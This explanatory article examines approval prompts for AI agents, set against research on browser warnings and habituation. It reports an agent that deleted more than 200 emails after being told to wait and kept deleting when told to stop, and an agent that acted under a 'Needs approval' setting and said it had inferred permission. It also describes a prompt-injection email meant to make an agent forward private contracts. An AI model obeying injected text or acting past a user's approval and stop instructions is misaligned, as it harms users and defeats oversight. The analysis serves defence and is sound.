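# Human approval prompts for AI agents and why people stop reading them

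## What an approval prompt is and how it is meant to stop a hijacked agent

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or deny a risky action before an AI agent takes it. The software around the agent shows the prompt and runs the action only if the person allows it. An agent here is a language model connected to tools through which it can act, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. Agents work on their users' behalf for long stretches, they make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them. The prompt is meant to give a person the chance to stop a harmful action, whether it comes from a mistake or a trick. Browsers have long shown similar dialogs for suspicious websites, phones for location data, and operating systems for administrator rights.

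Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's inbox. The agent opens forty messages, including one from a stranger. Below an ordinary paragraph about an invoice, that message tells the assistant handling the mailbox to find the files named "contracts" and forward them to an outside address for verification. The user hasn't opened the message, but the model has read it and may treat the instruction as part of its job. If it does, its next output is a request to forward three private files to someone the user has never heard of.

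Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. An agent that acts on such text is a hijacked agent. Agents are vulnerable because language models receive instructions and data in one stream, whereas a conventional program can keep them apart. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes this mixing as unavoidable in agents.

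An agent can also do damage without an attacker. It might archive all forty messages when the user only wanted a summary. Overreach is any action that the user's task did not call for, whether or not an attacker caused it. Overreach matters most when the action is consequential, meaning that it is hard to undo or reaches outside the user's own workspace. Sending, paying, deleting and publishing are all consequential actions.

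An approval prompt is attractive against a hijacked agent because nobody has to spot the injected line. The software only has to detect that the agent is about to send an email, and the user only has to remember that they didn't ask for one. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue for having a person make this decision because requests such as "fix this bug" are too vague for a machine to check actions against. They add that some of the missing context exists only in the user's head, so a more capable model would not recover it, and that a second model set to guard the first can be compromised by the same injected text.

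### The approval loop

A language model cannot send an email by itself. It writes structured text that names the email tool and specifies the recipient and attachments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads that text and makes the call. The harness is in control until it makes the call, so a check belongs before that step. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a similar check in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A small program between the agent and the tool can inspect each call and apply rules before passing it on.

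The harness next compares the proposed action with its rules. For example, in the Manual mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users can add their own rules. An allow rule lets a class of actions run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode, where the agent otherwise acts with almost no prompts.

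Matching an action to a rule is difficult because the harness has to work out from a command's text what the command would do. Suppose the user lets the agent edit anything in a project folder, and the folder contains a link to a file outside it. A check that looked only at the link's path would approve the edit. Claude Code follows the link first and does not automatically approve the write if the target is outside the folder. Some commands for PowerShell on Windows contain quotation marks that the harness cannot interpret with certainty, so it asks the user.

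Products differ widely in when they ask for approval. Some run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach, and ask only when an action would go outside those limits. Wang and colleagues sorted the triggers they found in products and research prototypes into six types, which would handle the forwarded contracts quite differently.

| What causes the pause | Examples in Wang and colleagues | Result for the forwarded contracts |
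|---|---|---|
| Any action | Claude Code's Manual mode; the restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI | A prompt, one among many |
| An action that leaves the sandbox | OpenAI's Codex; GitHub Copilot's agent mode | A prompt, if sending mail counts as leaving |
| An estimate of high risk | The code editor Cursor; RTBAS, a research prototype | A prompt, if the estimate is high enough |
| A match with a list of dangerous patterns | Claude Code's blocklist; several plugins | No prompt unless the list covers mail |
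| A rule the user wrote | Claude Code; GitHub's Copilot CLI | Depends on the user's rule for mail |
| The agent's own low confidence | Microsoft's Agent Framework | Probably no prompt, since a hijacked model may report no doubt |

The prompt appears when a rule requires a person's approval, and what it shows varies widely between agents. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions, a feature that lets the chatbot call outside services, and the default setting of Manus, a general-purpose agent, show little more than a question about whether to allow the action. Claude Code shows the raw command or, for changes to files, a diff, which shows the lines that would change. Devin, a software-engineering agent, presents a whole plan for approval before it starts work, and later the finished code.

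The user can then typically allow the action once, allow it for the rest of the session, allow it always, or deny it. Choosing "always" stores an allow rule, so the next action of the same kind passes the rule check without a prompt. Wang and colleagues found that some form of remembered choice was the most common arrangement in production, and they point out that every such approval expands what the agent may do. Only two of the systems they examined, Cursor's administrator policy and the open-source agent OpenClaw, offered any way to narrow those permissions again. A few products offer other choices. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action before approving it, for example to remove a wrong recipient. Claude Code can add an option to its shell-command prompts that approves the command and lets a model make the approval decisions for the rest of the session.

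The harness makes the call if the user approves it, and otherwise blocks it and reports the refusal to the model, which then continues. A denial stops only that one action. The injected line is still in the text the model is working from, so a hijacked agent may try to reach the same goal another way, for example by uploading the contracts to a file-sharing site. That proposal has to pass through the loop too, and the user has to recognise the attack again.

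When a developer runs Claude Code from a script with nobody there to answer prompts, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or program that grants it. Security engineers call this failing closed, which means blocking an action when in doubt.

### Prompts the harness enforces and questions the model raises

In the loop just described, the model doesn't control whether a prompt appears. Many agents also have a second safeguard that can look identical on the screen. The vendor trains the model to ask before doing something serious, or the user tells it to. In this case the harness would run the action immediately if the model proposed it, so the safeguard works only if the model writes a question to the user instead of a tool call.

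This arrangement is weak against a hijacked agent. The attack and the safeguard both work by influencing what the model writes next, so a successful attack also defeats the safeguard. An attacker who can get the model to forward the contracts can use the same message to tell it that the user has already agreed or that no confirmation is necessary.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the written rules that users give to agents. Claude Code reads plain-language instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and Cursor has a similar rules file. Nothing outside the model enforces these rules. Among the 14 production systems with some kind of written policy, they count five policy layers that depend on the model's own compliance, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave." They rate checks by a second model as somewhat stronger, rule engines that run without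 a model as stronger still, and operating system restrictions as the most reliable.

That judgment slightly understates the value of training models to request confirmation. The training can work most of the time, and a model may detect ambiguity in a request that no stored rule covers. This makes it useful as an extra layer of protection, but problems start when a user assumes the model will always request confirmation.

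Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, made that mistake in public in February 2026 while using OpenClaw to manage her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to go through another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 messages. Yue ordered it to stop by instant message, according to screenshots described by Krebs on Security (2026), but it kept deleting. She could not stop it from her phone and wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

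Yue attributed this to compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows the limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue's real inbox was much larger than the test inbox and triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait for approval. Evidently, no rule in the harness required a prompt before a deletion.

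No attacker was involved. Yan opens with the case and concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may step in too late once an agent is running. The evidence is thin in one respect, because the press coverage, including Fortune (2026), relies on Yue's own posts and her own diagnosis. It still supports the narrow point that a harness rule requiring a prompt for every deletion would not have depended on what the model remembered. The agent's weeks of good behavior on the test inbox were also weak evidence of how it would behave on the real one, because the instruction was lost only when the volume of mail increased.

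### How common the prompts are and what five products did

Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026, including coding agents, computer-use agents, and enterprise platforms. Fifteen of them (71%) had some form of runtime approval, sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, and fourteen let users write rules. None of the 21 labelled data as trusted or untrusted, or used a model to check each action against the user's original request, although both approaches are popular with researchers.

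Companies rely heavily on approval prompts, while security researchers have mostly tried to design systems that don't depend on them. Only five of the 59 academic papers in the same analysis dealt with runtime approval. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026 and found three that rely on the user's decision for enforcement.

Wang and colleagues read the industry's choice as large-scale validation, because companies working independently all adopted human involvement and so must have learned from experience that it works. The inference is weaker than they make it sound. An approval dialog is easy to build and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome towards the user who clicked, so vendors would have reason to ship one even if it caught few attacks. The count is also based on documentation, and one researcher classified most of the products, with spot-checks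 from a second. A product qualifies if it has at least one approval mechanism, even if most users never see it. Claude Code is among the fifteen, although in later versions Anthropic has made review by a model the default mode for interactive terminal sessions.

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five agents from two companies: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and Codex. They created new accounts, gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, and asked for simple jobs such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the jobs under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the withdrawal had worked.

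Four of the five asked the user for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest. It required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to switch this off or approve actions in advance. Codex asked by default, but users could turn on a clearly marked option for automated review.

Claude's chatbot was more confusing. It offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" as settings for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had tagged the call as needing no approval. When asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from the request. The log entry is good evidence, though a model's account of its own behaviour is not. The authors reproduced the result on at least three occasions in June and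 July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft harms nobody, but somebody who selects "Needs approval" will reasonably believe that a fixed rule makes the agent ask before it acts in the mailbox. In this product, the software could override that rule without telling the user, who could prevent this only by withdrawing access to the tool altogether.

ChatGPT's agent mode was the exception. It gives the model a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for that browser. They report that users could not approve or deny the agent's actions, and that it freely did things that required permission elsewhere in ChatGPT, such as opening Gmail.

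This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description. Its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, promised that the agent "requests permission before taking actions of consequence" and that users can interrupt it or take over the browser at any time. The help page, *ChatGPT agent*, lists confirmations for high-impact actions, refusals of disallowed tasks, monitoring for prompt injection, and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. It also warns that these measures do not remove all risk.

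ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reports OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT agent requires "active supervision" to send an email and refuses high-risk actions such as bank transfers. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists checking out a shopping cart as an action that needs the user's input. It also notes that if the agent asks for feedback and the user gives none, it can in some cases proceed anyway rather than failing closed.

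The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI reserves confirmations for a short list of actions that it picks itself, which includes buying something but not opening a mailbox. Michael and Roesner looked instead for a permission that the user could set, and found none. The gap matters in the inbox example because the injected line gets in when the agent reads the mail. A user also cannot tell whether a confirmation comes from the harness or from the model's training, and agent mode had no setting to guarantee that the agent would ask when it was only likely to.

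### What has to go right

An approval prompt stops the agent from forwarding the contracts only if four conditions hold: the prompt appears for that action, it shows what matters about the action, the user reads and understands it, and what the agent then does matches the user's answer. Researchers measure a reviewer, human or machine, by its catch rate, the share of harmful requests it blocks. For illustration, if each condition held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the catch rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so a design with no glaring fault could still let about a third of attacks through.

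Whether a prompt appears depends on the trigger and on the permissions the user has already granted. A user who chose "always" for sending mail, perhaps when the agent was answering meeting invitations, won't see a prompt when the agent forwards the contracts. A prompt can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the user's choices, as with the Claude draft and the ChatGPT browser.

The prompt has to show the fact that gives the attack away. In the contracts example, that is the recipient's address and the names of the attachments. The prompt "Allow this action?" shows neither. A raw command may show both, but in a form that a programmer can read and most people cannot. Wang and colleagues observe that the most informative formats, diffs and plans, accompany the rarer kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt for a single command shows the least. Tool names don't help much either because,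 as Yan notes, tools can come from independent developers, and no central authority checks that a tool's name and description cover everything it does.

Even a complete prompt works only if the user reads it. Wang and colleagues write that one coding task can set off dozens of prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines." The usual name for this decline in scrutiny is approval fatigue. A user who does read the prompt must also notice that the request for a summary gives no reason for the proposed forward. That is easy in the example, but much harder when the task was "sort out the contract renewal" and sending files to outsiders is part of the job.

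The last condition is that what happens after the click must match what the prompt displayed. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the harness can refuse to run an action if other software alters it after the automated review. Michael and Roesner found that Claude Cowork's request for permission to delete files misstated how long the permission would last. Contrary to the request's wording, starting a new task did not cancel the permission in the old one, and it still applied if anyone reopened the old session. The gap between what the user approves and what the agent does can be widest when the user approves a plan, because the agent fills in the details later. A user who approves "send the summary to the team" has not seen the address that the agent will put in the recipient field.

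## What browser security warnings showed about clicking through

Browser makers faced the problem of unread security prompts long before AI agents existed, and they could count how millions of people responded. When a browser detects signs of an attack, it replaces the page with a warning and lets the user leave or continue. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which the user continues. Some studies instead report adherence, the share of warnings that users don't click through.

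Most of the research concerns two kinds of warning. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on Google's Safe Browsing list of pages that infect computers or trick people into revealing their passwords. The list is rarely wrong. SSL warnings concern the connection to a site. SSL (its modern form is TLS) encrypts the traffic between browser and site, and the site proves its identity with a certificate from an authority the browser trusts. A certificate that has expired, names another site or comes from an unknown issuer may mean that somebody on the network is impersonating the site to read the traffic, or that an administrator set up the server badly. The browser usually cannot tell which, so it leaves the decision to the user.

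### Laboratory results and their limits

The first experiments suggested that hardly anyone paid attention to the warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews these studies. In a 2006 study by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 participants clicked straight through an SSL warning in an early version of Firefox, and only one could later describe what it said. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine and colleagues (2009) showed 100 people an SSL warning when they tried to look up information on their bank's website and on a university library's. In both Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, 90% continued to the bank's site, while 95% and 100%, respectively, continued to the library's.

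Firefox 3 had a stricter warning, a full page that took several clicks to get past, and its click-through rates were 55% for the bank and 60% for the library. So even the study with the most pessimistic results contained evidence that design mattered. Part of the drop may have happened because the warning was hard to get past, since some participants found it so complicated that they asked to switch browsers.

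Being in a laboratory also gives people reasons to ignore a warning. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative sample, and 80% of the Firefox 3.5 users continued to their bank. More than 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. An earlier study of Internet Explorer 7 by Schechter and colleagues also suggests that the setting matters. Of its 57 participants, 53% clicked through, but only 36% of those who logged in with their own password instead of an invented one did.

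### Twenty-five million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided the problem by measuring ordinary browsing. Firefox and Chrome send usage statistics to their makers if the user consents, and the researchers added counters for how often people saw a warning and how often they left or continued. Between late April and early July 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 warnings.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
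|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most users turned back. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can protect people and that designers should not give up on warning users. The variation in clickthrough rates supports this conclusion, because the rates would have been high for every warning if people routinely ignored them.

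The Firefox SSL figure is less solid than Chrome's because it rests on 10,976 warnings from a pre-release version of the browser, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome. A click-through rate also means something different for each kind of warning. Anyone who continues past a malware warning is almost certainly taking a real risk, while someone who continues past an SSL warning may be right to do so if the only problem is a badly configured server. The statistics combine false alarms and attacks with no way to separate them, so they don't measure how many real attacks succeeded.

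Chrome also recorded how long people took to decide on SSL warnings. Of the people who continued, 47% clicked within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Chrome's warning ran to more than one paragraph, too long to read in 1.5 seconds. Many of the people who continued must therefore have decided based on its appearance or because they had seen it before.

The most common error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, accounted for 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings. Users clicked through 81.8% of these warnings, the highest rate for any error, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. They dealt with about half of the unknown-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, but the evidence is only a correlation across three types of error, and they also offer another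 explanation. A site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises them because the site used to work.

Some users were evidently paying attention. The difference between error types suggests that at least a minority noticed which error they had, and Firefox users unticked the box that would have made an exception permanent 21.3% of the times they opened the dialog for adding one. But very few looked for more detail. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the sample opened Firefox's "Technical Details".

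### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

Part of the 37-point gap between the two SSL warnings came from how the browsers remembered decisions. By default, Firefox stored a user's exception permanently, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who encounters two faulty sites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, while Chrome would record nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. Google's researchers later varied how long Chrome remembered a decision and saw adherence range from 56% to 70%, enough to put Chrome ahead of Firefox or behind it. Chrome 45 introduced a new policy for remembering decisions.

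Chrome also refused to open some important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, when their certificates failed. Firefox mostly let users choose whether to continue, and they probably turned back more often at sites like these. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment inside Chrome to isolate the effect of design. For ten days in August 2013, the browser randomly assigned a small share of its users to the standard warning or one of six experimental ones. Three added a picture to Chrome's warning, and three were versions of a Firefox replica. Across 130,754 warnings, the click-through rate was 67.9% for the standard warning and 56.1% for the faithful replica. Everyone in the experiment was using Chrome, so design must account for those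 12 points. The real Firefox warning also ended in a confirmation dialog, where 15% of people turned back. Including that dialog would add about 8 points (0.15 × 56.1), bringing the effect of design to roughly 20 points of the 37-point gap between Chrome and Firefox.

Minor design changes had almost no effect on the click-through rate. The researchers had expected a drawing of a watching face to make people more careful, but a drawing of a policeman left the rate at 68.9% and one of a criminal lowered it only to 66.5%. Adding Google's house colours to the Firefox replica made no difference. The replica also required two clicks to proceed, and 98% of the people who made the first click made the second. Firefox's own confirmation dialog, which contained technical information about the error, was a bigger obstacle, so an extra step may deter people only if it demands some effort.

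Users' trust in a site affected whether they clicked through far more than pictures did. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues studied 3,875,758 Chrome malware warnings in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014). Users continued past 25.4% of the warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those about new sites. On some days they ignored more than half of the warnings about familiar sites. The researchers expected this when the Safe Browsing list contained more familiar sites, but the daily figures showed no such link. They suspect news coverage or the appeal of the page played a part.

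They also asked 1,386 online workers what they would do in hypothetical cases. In the plainest version of the survey, 37% said they would continue to YouTube despite a malware warning, compared with 3% for an unknown blog. "I'd assume that the malware block is in error," one wrote about YouTube. This reasoning is natural but mistaken, because attackers can compromise a reputable site, for example through its advertisements. Participants who opened the pages with further information were just as likely as the others to say they would continue. Survey answers are a poor guide to how often people actually click through, though here the direction agrees with the field data.

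### Obedience without understanding

Google next redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the redesign. Its main goal was for users to understand that the threat was on the network, which data were at risk, and how likely a false alarm was. If users didn't understand the warning, the team wanted them to at least obey it.

The redesign began with the warning's wording. The old heading stated that the site's security certificate was not trusted. The new one was "Your connection is not private", followed by a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The new text lowered the reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade.

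The team then compared its new warning text with the text of four existing browser warnings in 7,537 one-question surveys. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the error while checking email, and offered two answers, that a hacker might read the email or that the computer might get malware. The correct answer, the hacker, was chosen by 37.7% of those who saw the old Chrome text and 49.2% of those who saw the new text, about what guessing would produce. Another question asked what a hacker could see if the error appeared on Bank of America's site. With either text, only 18% correctly chose bank statements. Most chose "all of the above", which included the documents on their own computer. Respondents were better at judging when a warning was likely to be a false alarm. Whichever text they saw, they rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site,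 which is correct because banks rarely misconfigure their servers.

The team also changed the layout, using what they call opinionated design, in which visual cues favour one choice. A bright blue button led back to safety, and the link to continue appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In a field experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, the new text raised adherence from 30.9% to 32.1% in the old layout and to 58.3% in the new one.

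Google released this version as Chrome 37 in August 2014. Adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62%. It was still 61% around the end of the year, so novelty is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise. Each percentage is based on more than 20 million warnings.

Many more people now obeyed the warning, but they understood it barely better than before. In her slides on the project, Felt sums this up as "Opinionated design works where text fails". That was a reasonable trade-off for a browser, where turning back is nearly always safe. The data don't show whether people turned back more often during real attacks, and some may have turned back only because they could not find the link to continue.

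### False alarms, stated reasons and the 90% claim

Felt's slides also list the goal of warning people only when they are under attack, and browsers were a long way from it. Acer, Stark and colleagues report in *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017) that causes other than attacks set off hundreds of millions of SSL warnings a month. They studied a sample of more than 300 million Chrome errors, reviewed over 2,000 reports by hand and wrote rules to diagnose the common causes automatically, aiming to eliminate harmless warnings. Eliminating these raises the base rate, the share of prompts that concern something harmful, and gives people more reason to take the next warning seriously.

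For *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings in the field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment of a real warning, asking why they had obeyed or ignored it. Users gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and there was no single dominant failure such as habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. This counts against the idea that people click only by reflex. It is weaker evidence against habituation itself, because someone who clicked after a second and a half may think of a sensible reason only when asked, and laboratory studies have measured habituation without relying on such answers.

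Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings in 2013, and the rate for even the most ignored type of error was 81.8%. After the redesign, the rate fell to about 38%. These field data do not support the common claim, repeated by Wang and colleagues, that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings. The nearest match is the 2009 laboratory result for Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, which came from 100 people using browsers that are long obsolete. In the same experiment, the rate for Firefox 3 was already far below 90%.

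### From browser warnings to agent prompts

A browser shows a warning because it has found a sign of trouble. An agent's approval prompt usually appears because the next action is of a certain type, such as sending mail, and most of the time the user wanted that action. Approval prompts are also far more frequent. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, whereas a single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

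The click-through rate is nearly useless for judging agent prompts. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure the catch rate, the share of harmful requests rejected, which requires knowing which requests were harmful.

The other big difference is whether the software can recommend refusal by default. A browser can advise everybody to turn back at a warning, because they lose only a web page. Denying an agent's request holds up the user's own work, and the harness generally has no evidence that denial is the better choice. If it made "Deny" the bright button and hid "Allow" behind a link, it would obstruct 999 legitimate requests to make one harmful request harder to approve. The most successful technique in the browser research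 is therefore hard to copy unless there is a specific reason to suspect a request.

A prompt that doesn't recommend an answer depends on the user understanding it, and understanding is where the Chrome redesign made the least progress. Agent prompts have an advantage here, since a request to send three contracts to a stranger is much easier to understand than a certificate error. But almost nobody opened the explanations behind links in Chrome and Firefox, so most users won't see the recipient's address if a prompt puts it behind a "Details" button. A second "Are you sure?" is also unlikely to help much, because the extra click in the Firefox replica deterred few people.

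The findings on reputation probably apply to agents too. A user who has watched an agent handle mail correctly for weeks is much like a regular YouTube visitor who sees a malware warning. The good record makes the danger hard to believe, but an attack can come from outside regardless of that record.

The browser studies also give no reason to expect more care from programmers, who see many of the approval prompts from AI agents. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. They treated Linux use as a rough sign of technical skill but did not test that assumption, and the pattern did not hold for every warning.

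The gap between laboratory and field results is also a reason for caution about experiments on agent approvals. Participants may approve requests that they would refuse at work, because their own files and money are not at stake. Others may realise that the study is about security and read each prompt more carefully than usual.

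## Why attention falls when prompts repeat

Approval fatigue has at least three causes. The first is habituation, in which the brain responds less to an image it has seen many times. The second is that people who almost never see a harmful request come to need stronger evidence before they call one harmful. The third is that some users decide, often reasonably, that reading every prompt takes more time than it saves. All three lead users to click "Allow" quickly, but they need different remedies. A dialog that changes colour may help a user who no longer notices it, but not one who has decided it isn't worth reading.

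### Habituation

For years, researchers mostly inferred habituation from behaviour. They saw people ignore a warning and assumed that repetition was the reason. Anderson, Vance and colleagues set out to close this gap in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016). Their team showed people security warnings in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The first of these studies, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), found that activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply by the second time people saw a warning.

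The usual explanation is that the brain stores a model of an image it has seen. When the image appears again, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares it with the model and responds less if the two match. The model fades during a break, so some of the response should return the next day.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested this on 15 people aged 19 to 29. The participants lay in a scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Every day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times in the same form, and another twenty appeared in four different forms, for example with a red background or a zoom animation. The other images showed ordinary software, and some of these were new each day so that the researchers could tell habituation from tiredness.

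Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. Attention recovered only partly overnight. The average gain was 0.37 of a stop, a small effect (a standardised difference of 0.23), and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day. The experiment gives little idea of how fast ordinary users habituate, because participants saw 160 security warnings a day, more than anyone sees at work, and had no decision to make.

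The same researchers measured decisions in a field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to download, try and rank three apps a day on their own Android phones for 15 weekdays. Before each download, a dialog listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four forbidden permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time or deleting their photos, and knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested those permissions. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough to be included in the results. They saw 7,248 dialogs in total, about five a day each.

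Students who always saw the same dialog rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. For students whose dialog kept changing its appearance, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. The drop can't be explained by risky apps being rare, since 37% of the dialogs contained a forbidden permission. Some of it may have come from learning, because students who installed a risky app presumably noticed that nothing bad happened. But both groups could learn that, and the only planned difference between them was the look of the dialog. The 21-point gap at the end is therefore good evidence that seeing the same image repeatedly lowers scrutiny by itself. The gap took three weeks to develop at five dialogs a day, and a programmer can get through five approval prompts in the first minutes of a coding task.

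### Prompts that look like other prompts

Habituation can also carry over to a dialog that the user has never seen before if it looks similar to familiar ones, which psychologists call generalisation. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found signs of this in *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, which people accept without reading when they install software, the more blindly users accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that stressed the choice was voluntary made users less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered responses from automatic ones, but they could only presume that licence agreements had taught users the habit.

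In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) got people into the habit of dismissing notifications during the experiment itself. They paid 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons against the clock. After each picture, a small notification showed the worker's score, and the worker had to click "continue". Once per worker, an imitation Firefox message replaced the score notification, after either the first picture or the fifteenth. Workers who saw it after the fifteenth had already dismissed fourteen score notifications.

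One of the imitations, a request for the user's location, looked very much like the score notification. The reported odds ratios imply that about 25% of workers accepted it when it came first and about 46% when it came fifteenth. They also answered faster when it came fifteenth, in roughly 3 seconds instead of 4.2. For a request to install a browser extension, which looked somewhat less similar, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, though this difference was barely significant in a one-sided test. Acceptance did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

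Tiredness could also have explained the result, so the researchers showed some workers a picture of a yellow duck instead of the security message. These workers reacted no faster to the duck when it appeared fifteenth than when it appeared first, which suggests that they weren't simply tired. The authors accept that people may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) followed this up with two field experiments and another fMRI study, in a paper also called *The Fog of Warnings*. They conclude that the carry-over happens unconsciously, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification when asked.

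When an agent uses the same dialog for every action, users can become habituated even to kinds of requests they have never seen. A user who has approved fifty requests to read a file or run a test is already habituated when the agent asks to forward three contracts, even if it has never asked to send mail before.

### Rarity and the threshold for suspicion

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This happens even in work like airport screening, where each bag is different and screeners have no single image to get used to. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed the effect with volunteers who searched cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists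 have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of mammograms, baggage scans and road scenes, and in trained radiologists and security officers as well as novices.

In signal detection theory, a reviewer may miss more harmful cases because of lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. The criterion is how suspicious the reviewer must be before objecting. Suppose each approval prompt raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. A reviewer who denies everything above 1 catches 84% of the harmful prompts and wrongly denies 16% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer raises the criterion to 2, the catch rate falls to 50% and wrongful denials fall to about 2%, even though the reviewer can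 tell the two kinds of prompt apart as well as before.

The search experiments fit this pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% when only the rarity of targets changes. It attributes the rise mainly to a shift in the criterion, with little change in sensitivity. False alarms usually fall at the same time, as expected if people only need more evidence before they report a target. People also stop searching sooner, which could matter when an approval prompt shows a long raw command, because the harmful part may be near the end.

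A higher threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. The best threshold depends on how rare harmful prompts are and on what each kind of error costs. In the example, it is

threshold = 1 + ½ × ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)],

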